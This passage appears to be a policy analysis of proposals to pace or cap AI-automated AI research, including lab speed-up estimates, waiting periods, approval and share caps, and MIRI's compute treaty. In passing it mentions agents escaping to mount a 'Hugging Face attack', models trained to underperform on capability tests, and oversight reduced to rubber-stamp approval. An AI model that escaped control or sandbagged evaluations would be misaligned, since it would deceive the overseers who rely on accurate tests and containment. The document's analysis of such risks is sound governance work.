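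How far this conflicts with the other papers depends on what they mean by an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which Ord thinks is hard to achieve. Chan and colleagues mean only that years of progress happen in months or less, and Ord's argument does little to rule that out. He says that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers. All of them agree that automating AI research would not guarantee either kind of explosion.

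### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Chan and colleagues' model describes what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. In this loop, more capable models increase research effort, more research effort improves the software, and better software makes the models more capable. For each of these three steps, they look for an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

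They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. From these figures, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

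To estimate how far away that threshold is, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. If so, each point raised productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make them about nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the gap is very likely larger. But 9% is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think each new point now adds more than it used to.

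The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. If that were 1.9, the top of the range in Chan and colleagues' paper, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the rough estimate of 9%, and the conclusion would reverse. The comparison is loose, because Chan and colleagues' figure covers only research labour, while Cunningham and colleagues' also covers computing power. Two of the economists work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In their note for METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

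Ord argues that even better data from a limited period could not confirm or exclude an explosion, because that depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course. A reading might be above 1 because of a short spurt, or below 1 just before a breakthrough. He thinks such readings are some evidence, but that anyone watching for an explosion should also track how the loop's strength is changing and how quickly the generation time is falling. A law that took effect only when a measured value crossed 1 could therefore come too late or be triggered by a false alarm.

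### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Most of the published measures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged by that May. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The survey behind the fourfold figure asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower.

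On some narrow tasks, AI models are already well ahead of people. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 the best model averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 the average was about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human choice 64% of the time. This does not show that the model has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had gone wrong. Anthropic says people are still much better at deciding which problems are worth working on.

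Anthropic's index of research and development led by Claude stood at 26% in August 2026. This is also the company's own measure, and its own models made the ratings. Chan and colleagues date the starting figure of 1% to March, while other accounts date it to February. The index measures a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast.

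OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI measured this itself. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

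None of this shows how much faster AI as a whole is improving. Anthropic earlier argued that its staff's productivity gains would have to be about ten times as large to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, though it also doubts that the reported fourfold gain was real.

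For a more recent and more independent estimate, METR examined internal data and unreleased models at Anthropic and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Most of the benefit came from AI helping human researchers. The models could not yet make very significant contributions by themselves to the most important parts of training.

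A doubled pace is a large change, but it does not show that the loop sustains itself. If the pace stayed at twice its earlier level, AI would improve faster, as it would if Anthropic had hired many more people. The dangerous case is a speed-up that keeps growing, which a single estimate cannot reveal. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or do not specify which figures companies must report.

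## Proposals to pace or cap automated AI research

The case for limiting automated AI research is largely about timing. A ban on superintelligence might take effect too late, whereas a limit on automated research would apply while people still do enough of the work to notice when something is wrong. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI progress became ten times faster, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. During a 90-day safety review, the field would then make almost two and a half years' worth of today's progress, and the reviewers might still be studying a model that its developer had already replaced.

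Only the handful of companies that train frontier models would have to change how they work, although their customers might wait longer for better versions. Mistakes would also be easier to correct. If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, a government could lift the limit, and the companies would still have their chips, staff and methods, although the delay would have caused losses. But if, without a limit, AI systems went through several generations that nobody understood, no government could go back and do the research more slowly.

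Under a process limit, human researchers might still reach superintelligence with modest help from AI. The limit is therefore enough only for people who think such a system could be controlled, given time. People who think nobody could ever control one would want a ban on superintelligence as well.

### Asking for the ability to slow down

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for tools rather than a limit. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) strongly endorsed the request and said he would have gone somewhat further.

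The letter's modest wording probably helped it spread. People who wanted an immediate slowdown and people who hoped never to need one could both sign it, and the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan report more than 1,300 signatories and say that judging what the letter means for government policy first requires explaining what "pacing" is.

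The US government had already shown that it could hold back a single model. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But withholding a model from customers does not by itself stop its developer from using it for research, and American export controls do not bind a Chinese lab working on its own models.

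Anthropic had asked for something a little stronger in June, the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development as a whole. It expected to use this option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. One company could pause by itself immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which company led.

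Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better individually by going ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. By then the leaders of two rival companies were saying similar things, which makes an agreement easier to imagine, though companies would still be tempted to break it.

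### Amodei's three steps and the waiting period

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, to build trust, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law made such cooperation difficult. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that the steps need not strictly follow this order.

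His urgency came partly from the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, align and test models, and work out what happens inside them. He also wanted democracies to keep their lead in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

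Amodei's two aims, gaining time and keeping the lead, are hard to combine. According to the technology newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), he thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the extra year or two he hopes for would use up that lead. Democracies acting alone would have to accept a shorter delay or slow China down too, which the export controls are presumably meant to do.

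Amodei's November essay makes a more specific proposal, for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. Beyond certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

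Such a wait has little effect at first but a greater one as research speeds up. If a company takes four months to produce each new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 11%. If automation cut the work to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle. A 90-day wait would limit a company to at most four generations a year, however fast its agents became, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. In Toby Ord's terms, the law would set a minimum generation time for the research loop.

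The words "significantly more capable" create a loophole. A developer could train 15 versions, each 5% better than the one before, and end up with a model more than twice as good without ever taking a significant step. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each version with the last model that went through the waiting period. The purpose of the research is harder to police. Anthropic's rule lets staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, but work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also tends to make it more useful.

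In September, Dave Karpf objected to the idea that the industry should set its own pace (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Their remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how much influence Amodei should have over the rules.

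In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others did. By November it had postponed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for them, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is some evidence that a leading company can slow down before its rivals do, at least briefly. But Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if the burden became too great. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think the legislation he wants would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

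### A treaty that delays superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a far more ambitious plan in *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. The plan is written as a scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it to 2040.

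Kokotajlo thinks that in an AI race, people would more likely than not lose control of AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, the plan has four principles. The first is a process limit that prohibits rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so that AI keeps improving at something closer to its historical pace. The scenario also includes an outcome limit. The governments reach their agreement in 2029, hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, and then maintain a formal pause until 2040 while researchers work on safety.

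The plan is therefore much wider than Amodei's waiting period. Semafor describes it as a temporary pause of frontier research. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, reads it as a treaty on computing power, which would make it partly an input limit. Like supporters of the narrower proposals, its supporters want the benefits of advanced AI eventually. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor.

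Another of the four principles is total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, argues that open research would let people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. It would also make a secret lead harder to build. But a published method is available to everyone, including governments and companies outside the agreement, so this openness makes most sense once the agreement covers all the serious competitors.

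The plan depends on the two governments agreeing. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, describes how a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation after several alarming incidents and China accepts. The scenario shows what an agreement might contain if both governments wanted one, but gives little reason to expect that they will.

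### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare several tools in advance, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. Governments would first need information, so companies would report what fraction of research contributions come from AI, how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they supervise their agents. Auditors might work permanently inside some companies, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

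Governments could then attach requirements to further development, such as monitoring the agents closely or consulting more of the people affected. They could also limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Clear wording reduces this danger because it gives officials less room to decide case by case. The proposals so far word the central rule in four ways, and a company could get round each of them.

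### Requiring human approval

Scientists made the oldest of the four proposals. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, without explicit human approval and assistance.

An agent that began training its own successor without anyone's permission would clearly breach such a rule. Less extreme cases depend on what a person has to approve. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined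 work, for about $18,000, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. If the law required approval only for each project, a single approval would have covered all 800 hours, whereas a requirement to approve each experiment would have made the agents stop before every one.

More frequent approval creates a different problem. Suppose a manager receives 400 proposed changes in an eight-hour day. To approve them all, she can spend only 72 seconds on each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can do 24 a day, and the company needs 17 managers to keep up. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. A company in that position would be tempted to give the manager short AI-written summaries and a button that approves everything. Its records would still show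 a name and a time beside every change, as the law required.

This can happen even if she is diligent and honest. If the agents' proposals are usually good, she will usually be right to approve them, and it is hard to stay alert for the rare exception. She may also lose the skill to judge them as she does less of the research herself. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

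A law could require more than a manager's signature. Inspectors could ask her to explain a sample of the changes she had approved, or plant faulty proposals and count how many she caught, as airports test screeners with images of fake weapons. But people miss faults even when they are trying to find them. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that were behind past incidents on claude.ai. Companies could rely more on such reviewers, but the law would then depend on AI to supervise AI, which Chan and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

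A cruder remedy is to limit how many changes one person may approve in a day. Its main effect would be to slow the research, even if the reviewers noticed nothing. The Beijing statement instead requires human *assistance* as well as approval. A manager who only pressed a button would arguably not be assisting, but the statement does not specify how much help a person has to give.

### A ceiling on AI's share of the research

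A second kind of rule would cap the proportion of a company's research that AI does. This would keep people in the process, because total research could not exceed a fixed multiple of what the company's people do. The limit would be twice their work under a 50% cap, five times under an 80% cap, and 20 times under a 95% cap. A company would breach the rule if AI's share exceeded the cap over some period, such as three months.

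Deciding what a cap should count is difficult. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its main codebase. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more because they include scripts and experimental code. Even the lower figure leaves out some of Claude's work, and other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Anthropic's separate index of research led by Claude stood at 26% in August. Under a 50% cap, the company would be far over the limit by either measure of code but well under it by the research index.

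Companies could also manipulate the total. If agents complete 600 of 1,000 tasks, their share is 60%. If the company then gives its staff 200 trivial tasks, the share falls to 50%, although the agents do as much as before. Weighting tasks by importance would prevent this, but someone would have to judge importance, and the most important idea may be a single task among thousands. As with token approval, a manager could also take nominal charge of a project that agents had planned and carried out.

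The strictest cap on automated AI research would be a ban. An unconfirmed report in June 2026 described an American bill that would impose a five-year moratorium on AI that builds AI. Its effect would depend on how "builds" was defined. If the term covered any AI-written code used in training a model, the bill would outlaw how frontier companies now work. If it covered only systems that create a successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by keeping a few people in the process.

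### A limit on how fast capabilities rise

Governments could restrict how fast AI capabilities improve, regardless of who does the research. Such a rule might limit the length of task that models can reliably complete. Anthropic reports that this length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. At the current rate, the best model a year later would manage tasks of about 96 hours. A rule that restored the earlier pace would allow about 39 hours, and a company that trained a model above that limit would break the rule.

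Under this rule, inspectors would not need to know whether a person or an agent had the decisive idea, and a company could not escape by adding trivial work for its staff. Unlike a limit on automated research alone, the rule would cover a sudden jump that came from human researchers or better chips. However, it would also delay a safe and useful jump.

A scheduled limit on the length of tasks that models can handle would depend heavily on the test used to measure it. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a test cannot distinguish 40-hour models from 100-hour ones, a regulator cannot use it to enforce a limit between them. A company might also improve abilities that the test does not cover, or train a model to underperform on it. Because developers often learn what a model can do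 only after training it, some would breach the limit by accident. The law would need to specify whether they had to delete such a model or could keep it unused until the schedule allowed its use.

A more patient company could obey the limit every year and still prepare to break it. Its agents could keep finding better training methods while it left most of them unused. Its models would improve on schedule while its knowledge got further ahead of them, so it could make a large jump as soon as the limit ended. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict the research as well as the models.

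### Safety conditions for each scale-up

The last approach would let a company expand its automated research whenever it met certain conditions, rather than at a fixed speed. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring robust monitoring and isolating some systems on networks with no outside connection. Isolation addresses the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's thresholds would similarly let capabilities rise as long as safety and security kept up.

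This form is probably the most attractive to companies, since it rewards safety work with permission to go faster. Its severity depends on the conditions. A requirement to prove that a company's agents would never pursue goals of their own would amount to a ban, because nobody could currently meet it, while almost everyone could meet a requirement only to describe their precautions. The law would also have to define a scale-up. A company might keep the number of agents constant but give each one more computing power, or let it work unsupervised for a week instead of a day. Either change could matter as much as adding more copies.

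Companies could also treat the conditions as paperwork. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but says he does not know how to specify a report that a determined company could not easily game. He argues that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Embedded evaluators could expose such a gap, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. But according to Mowshowitz, neither company has yet given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they would see valuable trade secrets.

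## The view that computing power and research must be limited more widely

A waiting period or a cap on AI's share of research would leave human researchers free to keep making AI more efficient, as they did for years before coding agents could help them much. Some people who want to prevent superintelligence therefore think a narrow limit would fail by itself. The most detailed alternative is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The paper drafts a treaty between the United States and China, which other countries would later join, that would limit both computing power and research, potentially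 for decades.

Supporters of wider limits argue that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so governments have to stop AI development well before that point. Governments cannot inspect the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but they can count the chips needed to train it. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed, so a limit on chips will eventually fail unless governments also limit the research behind those algorithms.

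### What the treaty would forbid and allow

The treaty measures training by the number of operations it uses.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report of code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

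The ban's threshold is a tenth of the computing power that would trigger the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ban's threshold by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to allow for improvements in algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which resembles the disempowerment test in the American bill. Inspectors would not have to apply this definition to a particular model, because the treaty treats any unauthorised training above the limits as aimed at superintelligence. This avoids arguments about which humans and which tasks to compare a model with, but, like the pause in the American bill, it also restricts harmless large models unless their developers obtain an exemption.

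Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

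The research rules cover better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. An international office would classify each kind of work as "controlled", meaning that governments monitor it, or "prohibited". Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

That office would belong to a Coalition Technical Body, which would also track chips, check how their owners use them, and propose changes to the thresholds. An Executive Council would sit above it, with initially just the United States and China as members, each holding a veto. The technical body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

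People could keep using existing models, including those behind ChatGPT. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and robots for specific tasks would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. The technical body could also allow training above 10^24 operations for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. A company that sells a coding agent to banks could keep selling it but could not train a much better one, whether people or agents did the research.

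### Stopping before anyone knows where the danger begins

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so the sensible thing is to brake now.

Waiting for clear evidence of danger would be especially risky because a finished model is easy to copy. *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a country announced that it had deleted a dangerous model, its rivals could not confirm that every copy was gone.

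But governments know something about where the danger begins. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and none of them was a superintelligence. Governments could set the limit near the largest models already in use and raise it in small steps, with tests at each. Scher and colleagues also rely on experience with existing models to judge how much training appears safe.

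They would presumably answer that the tests are unreliable and that one mistake could be irreversible. This is a good reason to stop early, but it does not favour any particular threshold. Someone who feared the unknown enough could use the same argument for a limit of 10^23 or 10^21 operations. The choice depends on how likely a sudden jump in ability is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

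### Counting chips instead of judging abilities

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but that becomes clear only after training. They propose limiting computing power instead because a few companies control its supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. China has its own emerging supply chain, which makes chips harder to count, but probably not impossible.

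Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Yet the treaty requires countries to find every cluster of more than 16 chips.

They chose 16 because a cluster that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, which makes cheating with it impractical. At the same efficiency, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need only 12 days. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, more than outsiders think GPT-4's training took. That might be alarming with algorithms much better than those of 2023, but it would not be with the 2023 algorithms, since companies have sold better models than GPT-4 for years.

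A count of training operations also misses some sources of ability. Many recent models perform better when they spend longer working on an answer, which uses computing power after training. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, can also give the small model some of the large one's ability with relatively little computing power. The treaty's list of approved techniques could exclude distillation, but only for training above 10^22 operations. Counting chips therefore gives governments a definite number to enforce, but that number is only an approximate measure of the danger, and its relationship to the danger changes over time.

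### The falling cost of a fixed capability

If better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability to a third each year, a project that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. If the cost falls to a sixth each year, the same project will cost about $4.6 million in three years, which many universities and criminal groups could afford.

The table below also shows how long it would be before a training run that now needs 10,000 H100s could fit on 16, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored. These figures are for a case in which the run takes the same amount of time and nobody restricts research.

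| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Cost of a $1 billion project after three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $125 million | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | $37 million | 5.9 years |
| 6-fold | $4.6 million | 3.6 years |
| 20-fold | $125,000 | 2.1 years |

Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual progress in algorithms, that would cut the cost of the $1 billion project to about $17 million in three years.

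Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between threefold and fourfold, including a guess by Dario Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5-fold from the length of tasks that models can complete, although part of that calculation relies on only two model families.

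Other methods give much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability directly and finds that the computing power needed falls twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. It calls this method quite unreliable because there are so few data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts a reduction of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold. One reader discussing that post on the forum LessWrong accepted falls of 16- to 26-fold as roughly right for the cost of reaching a given test score, but thought they overstated algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing power needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates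 by almost a factor of ten.

These estimates mostly describe how quickly the computing power needed to copy an existing ability falls. No one has reached superintelligence, so there is no known starting amount to divide by three or six each year. How much models can improve with a fixed amount of computing power matters more for the treaty. The *Rosetta Stone* paper's direct estimates of this improvement are also very uncertain, with the highest 16 times the lowest.

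A more serious objection is that algorithms might improve more slowly under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large models much more than small ones. Because companies were increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, these two changes could look like a steady stream of innovations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computing power had not grown.

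If this is right, a cap on training would also slow algorithmic progress, and governments might not need to restrict research for many years. But the finding concerns pretraining and relies partly on extrapolation. Epoch AI thinks most of the progress may come from better data, which might help small models too. The treaty would also leave large models running, and people could use them to produce good training data for small ones. The cost of reaching a fixed capability has clearly been falling fast, but nobody knows how fast it would fall under the treaty.

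### Why the treaty restricts research as well

Governments could try to keep up with better algorithms by lowering the limit on chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the number of chips that people may own without monitoring would fall from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so within four or five years governments would have to monitor those as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

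A sudden discovery could leave governments even less time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different way of building AI might need few specialised chips or none. The possibility of such discoveries is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". It is also the strongest part of their case against relying only on a process limit. People did most of the research that produced the estimated threefold gains, so a rule restraining only automated research would have left nearly all of that progress unaffected.

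The restriction would be hard to define, though. A method that halves the cost of training a model to read hospital scans may do the same for a general-purpose model. The treaty permits research on specific applications only if the research does not advance general abilities, so officials would have to predict how others might use a discovery. If they were cautious, they would stop a lot of useful work.

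A research ban would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and say it is widely believed that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small team with ordinary computers might be able to discover a new method. In his talk, Scher calls checking compliance with the ban one of the plan's weak points. American courts might also strike down the ban as a restriction on free speech. They have never settled whether the government may treat nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, because the government dropped the best-known case in 1979.

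Automated research would make enforcement even harder, since interviews with human researchers reveal little about what AI agents are doing. The treaty lets people run existing models freely because its drafters judged, in August 2025, that those models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, Barnett still assumed that existing models were safe to run. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more harmful one. By then, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own measure. If current models meet Barnett's definition, governments would have to monitor how people use finished models, including on small clusters, which Barnett considers much harder than watching for large training runs.

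### Aguirre's scheme of tools and caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different combination of limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that he says is not the institute's official position. He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting over many steps without much supervision, generality means handling tasks beyond those a model was trained for, and intelligence means matching human experts.

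Aguirre wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI, in which at least one of these properties is missing or firmly controlled. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at an expert level but does nothing else. An adviser that answers questions in every field could be general and intelligent, as long as it did not act on its own. He thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI.

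The rules would become stricter as a system combined more of these properties. A developer could train a system strong in one of them without permission, but would have to register a system strong in two and get advance approval for a system strong in all three. Before releasing a system of the last kind, the developer would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level. Companies would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and their executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. The scheme would not ban such systems outright, but Aguirre expects most companies to give them up until they can make them controllable.

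Aguirre would ban anything above two caps on computing power until an international agreement lifts them. The caps are 10^27 operations for training, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and 10^20 operations a second for running a model, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. The second cap covers systems that become more capable by thinking faster or longer, which a limit on training alone would miss. Aguirre also closes a gap in MIRI's thresholds by counting the computing power used to produce a model's training data, so a large model's total would count toward that of a small model trained on its answers.

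Aguirre's scheme has higher caps than MIRI's treaty but might affect more products now on sale. In March 2025 he classed GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor highly intelligent. The coding agents of late 2026 can work for hours without supervision, handle many kinds of task and match experts in some fields. A regulator could reasonably class them as general, autonomous and highly intelligent, and their developers would then need approval before training a successor. MIRI's treaty would let companies keep selling the current agents but stop them from training much better ones.

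Aguirre admits his caps would become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and less relevant as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year, the training cap would have to drop from 10^27 to MIRI's 10^24 in a little over six years to keep out the same systems. If it fell sixfold a year, the cap would have to drop that far in less than four years. He would let an international agency lower the cap. He also suggests forbidding systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but he proposes no general restriction on research into better algorithms. His scheme is therefore easier to accept than MIRI's at first, but it would probably not last as long.

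### The price the treaty's authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would have to give up some of the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Exemptions for medicine and other narrow uses would preserve some of these benefits, but not those that only a better general-purpose model could provide.

The AI industry and financial markets would also lose a lot. Companies have bought chips and built data centres on the expectation that models will keep improving, and the treaty would remove that expectation. Scher compares AI with the chemicals that governments agreed to phase out to protect the ozone layer, whose market was worth about $10 billion at the time. In August 2025 Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion on the stock market. The comparison gives some idea of how much stronger the opposition would be, although a company's value is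 not the same as the size of a market.

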